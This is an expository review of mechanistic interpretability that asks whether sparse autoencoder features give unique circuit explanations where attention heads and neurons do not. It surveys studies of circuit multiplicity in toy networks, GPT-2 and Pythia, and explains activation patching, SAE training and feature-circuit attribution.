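# Do sparse autoencoder features give unique circuit explanations where heads and neurons do not?

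## What is the Rashomon problem, and what would count as escaping it?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by the computations inside it. An explanation usually names some internal parts of the network and states what each contributes to a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The Rashomon problem arises when several different explanations meet the same standard equally well. Researchers have run into it with explanations built from attention heads and neurons, which are parts of the network's architecture. Some of them hoped that the features a sparse autoencoder learns from the network's activity would instead give a single stable explanation.

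### From many models to many explanations

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories of what happened. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) used it to describe how, within one class of equations, many quite different ones often reach about the same lowest error. For example, an analyst might want the best five of 30 candidate variables for a regression. Of the roughly 140,000 possible choices, many will generally come within 1 per cent of the lowest error. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration. Two have only one variable in common and the third shares none with either, so each gives a different account of which variables matter. He found the same problem in neural networks when he trained a small one 100 times on simple data, with new random initial weights each time, and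 counted 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Later work made the idea into a set with a boundary. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set of a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ as

$$R(\mathcal{F}, f^*, \epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathrm{Loss}(f) \le \mathrm{Loss}(f^*) + \epsilon \},$$

where $f^*$ is the best model in the class and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance, small enough that the extra loss makes little or no practical difference. Somebody has to choose $\epsilon$, and the set grows with it. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, loosen the definition so that it covers several measures of performance at once, each with its own threshold. They also separate predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about a case, from explanation multiplicity, where the explanations of those models disagree.

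Models in such a set can differ greatly. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, describes a study in which he and 39 colleagues retrained image classifiers, language systems and medical models, usually changing only the random initial weights. The versions scored almost identically on the ordinary test set. On "stress tests", such as accuracy on pixelated images, their scores varied substantially more, sometimes by an order of magnitude. D'Amour compares this to a lack of identification in statistics. A quantity is identifiable when the data and the assumptions determine it uniquely, and test accuracy does not determine a network's inner workings.

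Better data may reduce the Rashomon problem. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, traces much of the effect to noise in the outcomes and suggests that it may be weaker where the outcomes are not random. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, found that near-optimal models' explanations of which input variables they relied on varied greatly with fewer than 128 training samples and became more similar as the samples grew. By that reasoning, a single trained network should be easy to explain, because its weights are fixed, its scores for a given input can be free of noise, and a researcher can query it as often as she likes.

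It turns out not to be easy, because inputs and outputs determine *what* the network computes, and the researcher now wants to know *how*. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether exactly one explanation of a given behaviour in a trained network meets the field's own criteria, a property they call identifiability. They count two explanations as incompatible if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different places. In networks small enough to search exhaustively, they found incompatible explanations that passed every test.

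*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, and that another training run could have produced an equally good network with different internals.

### Heads, neurons and features

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so the final vector is the sum of everything the layers contributed. The model uses that sum to calculate a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

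Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks do the computing. An attention head carries information from one token position to a later one. An MLP block works on each position separately, mapping its vector into a wider hidden layer, applying a simple non-linear function to each entry, and mapping the result back. Each entry of the hidden layer is a neuron. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research.

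A circuit is a subgraph of this computation that someone holds responsible for a behaviour. The favourite test case is indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom handed a book to", a competent model continues with "Anna". To find the heads behind this, researchers use activation patching, which takes three runs of the network:

1. Run the network on the original sentence and store its activations.
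2. Run it on a corrupted sentence, for instance one in which Anna does the handing, and note how its preference changes.
3. Run it on the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite the output of one head with the value stored from the original run.

If the preference for "Anna" comes back, the head matters. With $L$ for the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom", a common score for the head is

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

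If $L$ is 4 on the original sentence, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after the patch, the head scores 6/8, or 0.75. This kind of score is called an attribution, and it measures how much one unit contributed to a chosen output. In ablation, the researcher instead removes a unit's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its value from an unrelated input (resampling), and measures how much the output degrades.

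Neurons are awkward units for such an account because many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of one neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, name superposition as one hypothesised cause. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. Because there are more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles, and any one neuron takes part in many of them.

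The residual stream has a further difficulty, which is that its individual coordinates have no special standing. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights that connect to it, and get a network with exactly the same behaviour. Srinivas notes more generally, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, that an invertible transformation can make a representation unintelligible without changing what the model does. Neuron axes do have some meaning, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, but Srinivas regards this as an accidental structure that interpretability should not rely on.

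A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to find the directions. It is a small separate model, which researchers train on activations that they have recorded from the network. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, an encoder turns an activation $h$ with $d$ entries into a code $z = f_\theta(h)$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is usually much larger than $d$. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{h} = b + Dz$. The columns of $D$ are the learned directions, and together they make up the dictionary. Training minimises

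$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert h - b - D f_\theta(h) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \Omega(z) \,\right].$$

The squared term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The penalty $\Omega(z)$, often the sum of the absolute values in the code, keeps most entries at zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the squared term. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries. The error term, $h - \hat{h}$, is the part of the activation the SAE fails to rebuild.

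A feature is one entry of the dictionary together with its activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer; Anthropic's announcement of that work gives more than 4,000 features for a layer of 512 neurons. However, the loss does not depend on what the network computes next, so a direction can be useful for compressing the activations even if later layers don't use it.

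### Where the answer can multiply

Explanations of the sentence about Anna and Tom can differ at six points: the trained model, the units, the code for one activation, the scoring method, the selection of the circuit, and the meaning given to its parts.

The Rashomon problem can arise from the trained model, as Breiman described. Another training run yields a network that is just as accurate but may work differently inside.

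Explanations can also differ in their units. Heads and neurons have an advantage here because the architecture fixes them, so everyone who opens GPT-2 small finds the same 144 heads. The complaint against neurons was that they are hard to interpret, which is a separate problem from not being unique. Switching to SAE features adds a source of multiplicity, because the learned dictionary depends on its size, sparsity penalty, training data and random seed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats this as a real concern and describes SAE features as underdetermined.

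The code raises a similar problem even when the dictionary is fixed, because with more directions than dimensions, many codes rebuild the same activation. Suppose a two-dimensional space has a dictionary of three unit directions, one along each axis and one along the diagonal. The activation (1, 1) is one unit of each axis direction, or 1.41 units of the diagonal. A penalty on the sum of the entries favours the diagonal, since 1.41 is less than 2. If the network had written two separate pieces of information along the two axes, the diagonal code would hide that. In practice, the encoder outputs one code per activation and no one sees the alternatives. That code may not be the best even by the SAE's own loss, since, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, one encoder shared across all inputs can do worse than a separate search for each input.

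Scoring by patching requires a corrupted sentence, and there are many ways to corrupt one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, observe that different heads can look necessary depending on whether the corruption swaps the two names or alters the sentence template. The choice of ablation also matters. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than resampling them did.

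The analyst must then choose a search procedure and a cut-off to turn the scores into a circuit. Some networks also have two mechanisms for the same job, either of which may be enough on its own. Mahale varied seven analysis choices on GPT-2 small, using settings from published implementations: the search objective, the ablation, the corruption, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. He summarised each circuit in a short standard statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the work was spread. The statements disagreed for 73 per cent of pairs of settings, and for 59 per cent when he held the metric fixed. The study covers one model and one task, but it varied scoring and selection while keeping the network and units the same, so the disagreement must come from the analysis.

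The final step is to explain what each part of the circuit does. Méloux and colleagues formalise this step as a mapping from ranges of neural activation to the values of variables in an algorithm. A mapping is consistent if running the network and then translating its activations gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. Even a single fixed circuit can have more than one consistent mapping.

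### What a dictionary could remove

A feature dictionary cannot remove the multiplicity of trained models, even in principle, because researchers train it on the activations of whichever network they have. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore proposes fixing a library of concepts before training and forcing every network to pass its output through those concepts. A feature dictionary also does not settle the scoring method. Features can be patched or ablated just as heads can, and the researcher must still choose a corrupted sentence and a metric.

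A dictionary could help determine the units, at least where the network has no natural ones. Reconstruction alone does not determine the dictionary, since one can mix the columns of $D$, apply the inverse mixing to the codes and get exactly the same activations. Most such mixtures turn a code with a handful of active entries into one with thousands, so the sparsity requirement rules them out. If it rules out every alternative, the units and the codes are both determined. Whether it does is a mathematical question about the data and the assumptions.

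Features might remove some of the ambiguity in selection and meaning, but not all of it. If two neuron circuits compete only because each neuron does several jobs, so that different groups of neurons can produce the same useful signal, features that separate those jobs might leave only one candidate. Real redundancy would remain, because a good dictionary would contain features for both copies of the computation. A feature that is active in one narrow context also has fewer possible interpretations than the neuron that covers both citations and Korean. It may still have several, and Lamsiyah and colleagues describe tests for the case where one verbal description fits unrelated features equally well.

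With heads and neurons, the architecture fixes the units and the code, but SAEs leave both to be chosen. The case for SAEs thus depends on the hope that sparsity will settle these choices and that the later steps will be less ambiguous than they are with heads and neurons.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Papers in this area report that circuits or features are "stable", "consistent" or "faithful", but an explanation can have any of these properties without being the only one.

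An explanation is unique if it is the only candidate that meets the standard. Showing this requires a proof or an exhaustive search, because finding one good explanation doesn't rule out others. Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively, which was feasible because their networks were tiny.

Stability under retraining means that a procedure finds the same thing when run again with a different random seed. This is some evidence for uniqueness, but a procedure can also return the same answer every time because of an arbitrary rule built into it. Sheng and Fu found an example when they compared circuits from two versions of a transformer that predicts steps in logical proofs. The ten top-scoring heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random. Instability is just as hard to interpret,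 because even if a uniquely best dictionary exists, training runs may stop short of it in different places.

Consistency across inputs measures how far the same units, drawn from one set in one network, explain the behaviour from prompt to prompt. A low score is not necessarily a defect, because the network may use different mechanisms for two sentences, and a correct explanation should then differ between them.

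A circuit is faithful to the degree that running it alone or removing it has the effect claimed for it. Several circuits can be fully faithful at the same time, which gives rise to the Rashomon problem. A successful intervention also doesn't prove that the network normally works that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a case from Makelov and others in which patching along a certain direction changed the model's answer as predicted. One part of that direction tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other part could affect the output but was normally dormant. The patch carried the signal from the first part to the second, so it changed the answer by a route that the unpatched model had not been using.

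Almost any combination of the four can hold without the rest. For example, training might produce the same dictionary from every seed, and that dictionary might still leave out what the network uses. The same survey notes that recurrence across runs does not alone validate a feature's meaning.

### A definition of escape

An attribution method escapes the Rashomon problem if it gives the same answer to a fixed question, up to renaming and rescaling of features.

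The question has to specify the trained network, the behaviour, the inputs, the scoring method and how large the circuit may be. Otherwise, two researchers may give different answers simply because they asked different questions, which is not a problem. Méloux and colleagues likewise accept different explanations when they serve different goals or describe a system at different levels of detail.

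Renaming and rescaling features are harmless because they leave the reconstruction unchanged. Let one dictionary be $D$ and another $D' = DP\Lambda$, where the matrix $P$ only reorders columns and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ multiplies each by a positive number. If the codes change to $z' = \Lambda^{-1}P^{\top}z$, then $D'z' = Dz$. For example, feature 17 in one dictionary might become feature 4,032 in the other, with a direction twice as long and activations half as large, and still add the same vector to the model's activation. Any other difference counts as a different answer, including a feature whose direction blends two from the other dictionary, or a broad feature that the other dictionary splits into several narrow ones.

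The agreement also has to come from the network and the data. If every laboratory downloaded the same published dictionary, they would all report the same features, but the Rashomon problem would remain. Fixing the random seed by convention has the same flaw. When researchers pose a question, they may legitimately fix only the choices they can justify, and no one has a reason to prefer seed 3 to seed 4.

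Two numerical optimisations will never agree exactly, so any test of escape needs a tolerance for how close two directions must be to count as the same feature. The result can depend on that tolerance, just as the size of a Rashomon set depends on $\epsilon$.

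## How many different head and neuron circuits explain the same behaviour?

A network's architecture determines which heads and neurons it has, but not which of them belong in the circuit for a given behaviour. In a very small network, researchers can count the working circuits exactly by trying every candidate, but the count may not carry over to large networks. Results from language models are more relevant, but researchers can't try every candidate there. They have to search for circuits that work, and the results are harder to interpret because a search may assemble a working circuit that the model does not use.

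### Counting every explanation in a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained small MLPs to compute logic gates. Their main example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for a computer to go through every subgraph. They looked for explanations starting from circuits and also starting from algorithms, since researchers do both.

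Starting from circuits, they ran every subgraph with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. A neuron's activation is a continuous number, so this requires a cut-off above which it counts as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both its inputs are 0, 0.4 when only the second is 1, 0.7 when only the first is 1, and 1.1 when both are. With a cut-off of 0.2 the neuron computes OR, with 0.9 it computes AND, and with 0.55 it copies its first input. Any of these is acceptable as long as the later neurons have interpretations that fit with it. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

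Starting from algorithms, they listed 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT and would fit in a network of this depth. For two candidate algorithms, they looked for groups of neurons that might hold the intermediate values. To test a placement, they patched the chosen neurons' activations from one input into a run on another and swapped the corresponding values in the algorithm. The placement passed if the network and the algorithm gave the same output for every pair of inputs. In total, 159 placements passed, including some for each algorithm. So this one network had no unique circuit, interpretation of a circuit, algorithm, or location for an algorithm.

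As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70 per cent of the network.

Language models are far bigger than these toy networks, but they also perform far more tasks, which may counteract the effect of size on the number of explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, so some of the multiplicity seems to come from spare capacity. The experiments on toy networks can't show whether size or the number of tasks has the stronger effect in a language model.

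A somewhat larger test suggests that many different circuits can explain the same behaviour. They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. The whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, but those layers were too big to search for one. They also doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since one extra node is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

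### Pushing circuits apart in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for multiple circuits in GPT-2 small. They describe a circuit by its edges, where an edge carries the output of one head or MLP block to the input of a later one. The model has about 32,500 of them. To test a circuit, they set every other edge to zero and checked whether the model still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. (They call a circuit that can work alone like this a sheaf.)

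Their method extends an existing search procedure called DiscoGP:

1. Give each edge $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$. A sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a value between 0 and 1, which acts as the chance of keeping the edge.
2. Switch edges on and off at random according to these values, run the model with only the edges that are on, and adjust the $l_e$ by gradient descent. The loss rewards a circuit for doing the task and for having few edges. It also rewards completeness, which means that the edges left out should fail at the task.
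3. Store the resulting circuit as $R$ and start again with a penalty on reusing its edges:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

4. Repeat for as many circuits as required. The loss is now a weighted sum of four terms, one each for task performance, sparsity, completeness and overlap.

For indirect object identification, this produced one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both chose the right name on every test prompt. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them, an overlap of 0.041. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about double chance, but still very small. On eight other sets of prompts, mostly about grammatical agreement, the overlap between pairs of circuits ranged from 0.051 to 0.110, and accuracy was at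 least 91 per cent.

The penalty explains only part of the difference. Even without it, two runs from different random starting points shared less than a fifth of their edges (an overlap of 0.185).

The two circuits look more alike when compared by the parts they connect, with an overlap of 0.642. However, each circuit involves around 70 per cent of the model's parts, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.54, so the high overlap is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

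Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6 per cent accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Those 11 edges alone still scored over 90 per cent, which suggests that the circuits shared an important core. The researchers looked for the smallest part of this core that worked and found a chain of three edges, which runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and then to the output. On its own, this chain chose the right name 86.7 per cent of the time.

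They argue that even these edges are not essential, because removing any one of them from the intact model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher. But removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Deleting all three from the circuits already found reduced average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, and new searches that could not use these edges did not reach 80 per cent.

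They found good circuits without the three edges only after they separated the prompts by the order of the names. This makes the task easier because the answer is always the first name in prompts like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom handed a book to", and always the second name in prompts with the opposite order. A circuit for one order can output the name in that position without detecting which name is repeated. The result therefore doesn't show that the model can do the original task without the three edges.

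### Why different sets of edges can agree

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the right name's lead over the wrong one. If six edges contribute 0.9, 1.4, 1.7, 0.6, 1.1 and 2.3, the first three and the last three each add up to 4.0, so they form two circuits that share no edges but produce the same lead.

With enough edges, near-matches like this are unavoidable. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 edges out of 20. If no edge contributes more than 1 in either direction, every circuit's total lies between −10 and 10, and rounding to the nearest 0.001 leaves only 20,001 possible values. There are more circuits than values, so at least two circuits must round to the same value, which means their totals differ by at most 0.001.

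In general, let $E$ be the number of edges, $s$ the number in each circuit, $B$ the most any edge can contribute, $\delta$ the resolution, and $D$ the number of outputs to match, which is the number of prompts times the number of logits for each. Two circuits must agree to within $\delta$ on every output whenever

$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}.$$

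A stricter version of this condition guarantees a pair with little overlap. The answers can stay the same even if the agreement is imperfect. For example, if the logit of the model's preferred token leads by 3 and no logit changes by as much as 1.5, that token still has the highest logit.

The argument makes it plausible that many circuits in GPT-2 explain the same behaviour, but does not prove it. The right-hand side of the condition grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof counts one edge per head or MLP block, which gives 156 edges for GPT-2 small and at most about $6 \times 10^{45}$ circuits of any one size. With 100 prompts and only three distinguishable values for each, there are already $5 \times 10^{47}$ combinations, so the guarantee no longer holds. The more detailed graph in the experiments has many more circuits, so the guarantee can cover more prompts, but it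 still fails once there are enough of them. However, an edge probably has similar effects on similar prompts, so near-matches may be much more common than the guarantee requires.

The theorem also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, not with the full model. Chen and colleagues assume that both circuits are close to the full model, but the contributions in two circuits can have the same total and both circuits can still be wrong. The assumption that contributions add up is doubtful here too, because it is a reasonable approximation for small changes to a network, and these circuits remove more than 95 per cent of the edges.

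### Found or built?

The argument therefore depends mainly on the experiments, which also have a weakness. The search rewards a circuit for preferring the right name when everything else is set to zero. Heads and MLP blocks then receive inputs quite unlike their usual ones. With 32,500 edges to switch on or off, the search could build a new mechanism out of the network's parts instead of finding one that was already there.

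The three-edge circuit looks like an example. It keeps the input that determines what head 7 copies, but not the inputs that determine which tokens it attends to. With those set to zero, the head attends equally to every earlier token, so it can only pass on an average over the sentence. In the sentence about the shop, that average contains "Tom" twice and "Anna" once. If the head lowers the scores of the names it reads, it will lower the score of "Tom" more and so favour "Anna". This is inferred from the wiring, not measured, but if it is right, the circuit's way of solving the task depends on the head's normal attention being disabled.

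The completeness test raises a similar doubt about the two large circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about chance. Yet the remaining network contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, and the second circuit does the task perfectly by itself. Either the 96 shared edges are vital, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit. Neither possibility fits well with two independent mechanisms working side by side.

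Circuits are more similar when they have to meet a stricter standard. Chen and colleagues also tried Edge Pruning, another search method based on gradient descent. When its circuits for indirect object identification only had to get the task right, the least similar pair overlapped by 0.064. When they had to match the model's full probability distribution over next tokens, the minimum overlap rose to 0.340. On a task about completing Python documentation, the minimum rose from 0.109 to 0.344.

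Chen and colleagues think the stricter standard only makes circuits look stable, because it keeps edges that affect the output in general and have little to do with the task. Another possible explanation is that it rules out circuits that reach the right answer in ways the model does not. The numbers are consistent with both explanations. Even under the stricter standard, the runs did not all produce the same circuit. Of the 787 edges selected in at least one run for indirect object identification, only 226 were selected in every run.

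Search order, like gradient descent, can produce different circuits for the same behaviour. ACDC goes through the edges one at a time and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output. The order in which it visits heads within a layer is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues varied that order, using values from corrupted prompts for the deleted edges, the circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 were common to all of them.

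Language models clearly have some redundancy. As Chen and colleagues recount, Wang and others (2022) mapped a circuit for indirect object identification in which "name-mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When they ablated those heads, backup heads that had been largely inactive copied the name instead. McGrath and others (2023) found the same kind of compensation after removing important heads or layers and called it the hydra effect. Backups complicate attribution because a head can be mainly responsible for a behaviour and still appear unimportant if another head compensates when a researcher removes it.

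Chen and colleagues say their circuits differ from backups because the circuits are all active during normal operation. Their main evidence comes from networks with most edges set to zero, so it supports this claim only weakly.

Training can also change a network's mechanism without anyone searching for an alternative. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracks how the language model Pythia-1b learned to match verbs to singular and plural subjects. Early in training, two heads carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, and later a different head did. Accuracy was 99.0 per cent near the start and 94.8 per cent at the end. The weights had changed, so these are not two explanations of one network, but they show that training can reach more than one solution to the task. In the final mechanism, 18 neurons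 and one head carried most of the signal.

### Noise in the scores

Circuits can also differ because researchers estimate the importance of each part from a limited number of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated exact patching scores for every edge in GPT-2 small on a set of indirect object prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With the faster method most researchers use, which estimates the scores from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

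This noise changes which circuits the search finds. The same researchers drew 100 new datasets by resampling their prompts with replacement and repeated the search on each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.561 on average. When they instead used new prompts from the same generator, the overlap was 0.790.

Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one configuration gave a circuit for indirect object identification that overlapped by only 0.071 with the median circuit, but the circuits in that comparison had between 3 and 12 edges and differed from the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Differences between explanations this poor are not a Rashomon problem. The circuits for a task about comparing years were better, with errors mostly around 20 per cent, but their overlap with the median circuit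 still fell as low as 0.086. These results are a strong reason not to trust a circuit from a single run, but weaker evidence that many good circuits exist. Some of the variation between prompts may also be real.

### One mechanism under many circuits

Circuits with different edges may still produce the same behaviour in the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. Given a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated tokens, and then A B C again, the model should continue with D. They varied how common the tokens were, using four frequency bands and a mixture. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

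Circuits for different bands looked different, but two circuits from the same band differed almost as much. Depending on the model, the average overlap was between 0.366 and 0.763 for two circuits from different bands, and between 0.385 and 0.795 for two from the same band.

If the bands relied on different mechanisms, the edges that ACDC selected only for rare tokens should help mainly with rare tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by taking the edges common to all five conditions, adding the edges specific to one band, and measuring accuracy on every band. The other bands gained between 81 and 97 per cent as much as the band the edges came from. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the band-specific edges appeared in all three runs, compared with 57 to 82 per cent of the common edges. The researchers also swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable.

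Most of the known copying mechanism was in the common part, and between 85 and 100 per cent of it appeared in every condition. In this mechanism, some heads attend to the preceding token, and others, called induction heads, use that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next.

How much the shared core explains depends on how widely an edge must be shared to count as part of it. Edges present in all five conditions recovered between 13.7 and 71.4 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Edges present in most bands recovered at least 99 per cent in every model above 70 million parameters. Many of the edges present in most bands but not all seem to be interchangeable, so a circuit needs some of them but not a specific set.

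The evaluation method can hide this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search excluded. In this study, doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

The tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. After ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, the tests found that the mechanisms differed in both function and structure.

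This only partly answers Chen and colleagues. The searches that found the copying circuits had no overlap penalty, compared full output distributions, and replaced deleted edges with values from corrupted prompts instead of zeros. Chen and colleagues also found larger overlaps when they used conditions closer to these. The copying study does not show that circuits still share a mechanism when a penalty has reduced their overlap.

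Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one subgraph from a class of equivalent ones. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting even if they describe the same algorithm but place it in different parts of the network. The copying result therefore helps identify which algorithm a model uses, but is less helpful for identifying exactly which connections implement it.

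Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that circuits made of SAE features might remove the ambiguity that arises when one component has several functions, but they leave open whether feature circuits are any closer to being unique.

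## How does attribution to sparse features work, and why was it expected to be more stable?

Researchers find feature circuits much as they find circuits of heads and neurons. But an SAE's features are not part of the network, so they first have to express the network's computation in terms of those features. They can leave the network intact and split its activations into features, or replace its MLP blocks with sparse approximations.

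### Splicing features into the network

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) split the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, into features using SAEs trained on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at each layer. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions.

When the model runs, each SAE splits its activation $h$ into

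$$h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + r,$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction (a vector of length 1), $b$ is a constant and $r$ is the error term. Marks and colleagues put the right-hand side in place of $h$ in the running model. The two sides are equal, so the model's output stays the same. The features are now variables in the computation, and a researcher can change one or calculate how sensitive the output is to it.

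The error term $r$ equals $h$ minus the SAE's reconstruction. If the program recalculated $r$ after every change, raising a feature would raise the reconstruction and lower $r$ by the same amount, so every feature would appear to have no effect. Marks and colleagues therefore hold $r$ constant when they calculate the features' gradients. They also give $r$ its own score, since it accounted for between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the activations.

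### Scoring, selecting and testing

The score measures a feature's indirect effect, which is the change in a metric $M$ when the feature takes the value it has on a different prompt. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", let $M$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect is then the change in $M$ when the model runs on "The teacher" but the feature has its value from "The teachers". This is activation patching, except that the researcher inserts a value from the altered prompt into the original run instead of the reverse.

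Patching every feature separately would take far too many runs, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients. If $z_i$ is the feature's value on the original prompt and $z_i'$ its value on the other, the simplest estimate is

$$(z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i} = (z_i' - z_i)\,(\nabla_h M \cdot d_i).$$

Suppose a feature for singular subjects has the value 2 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and the gradient is −0.6. The estimate is (0 − 2) × (−0.6) = 1.2, so changing the feature from 2 to 0 should move the model towards "are" by about 1.2. The gradient for a feature is the gradient for the whole activation, measured along that feature's direction. Two runs of the model and one backward pass give the estimates for every feature.

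This estimate can fail when the output doesn't respond in a straight line. Suppose $M$ stays at 0 until the feature reaches 1 and then rises by one for every further unit. Moving the feature from 0 to 3 raises $M$ by 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was too low in the earliest parts of the model. They therefore used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at $N$ evenly spaced steps between the two values:

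$$(z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}\right|_{\text{step } k}.$$

With ten steps, the gradient in the example is 1 at seven steps and 0 at the other three, so the estimate is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, close to the true value of 2.

The score for a connection between two features is the product of the change in the earlier feature, its effect on the later feature, and the later feature's effect on $M$. For connections that skip over a block, the method subtracts the part of the effect that runs through the block. It averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the features, error terms and connections whose scores exceed chosen thresholds in absolute value. When the prompts share a template, the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes in the circuit.

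The last step is to test the circuit by ablation. Everything outside the circuit $C$ takes its average value over the dataset, and the faithfulness of the circuit is

$$\frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{full model}) - M(\varnothing)},$$

where $M(\varnothing)$ is the result when every unit takes its average value. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's performance. They also ablate the circuit itself and check that the rest of the model scores close to 0.

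### What the feature circuits showed

On four kinds of sentence that require a verb to agree with its subject, a feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuit destroyed the model's ability to do the task, but it took hundreds of neurons to have the same effect.

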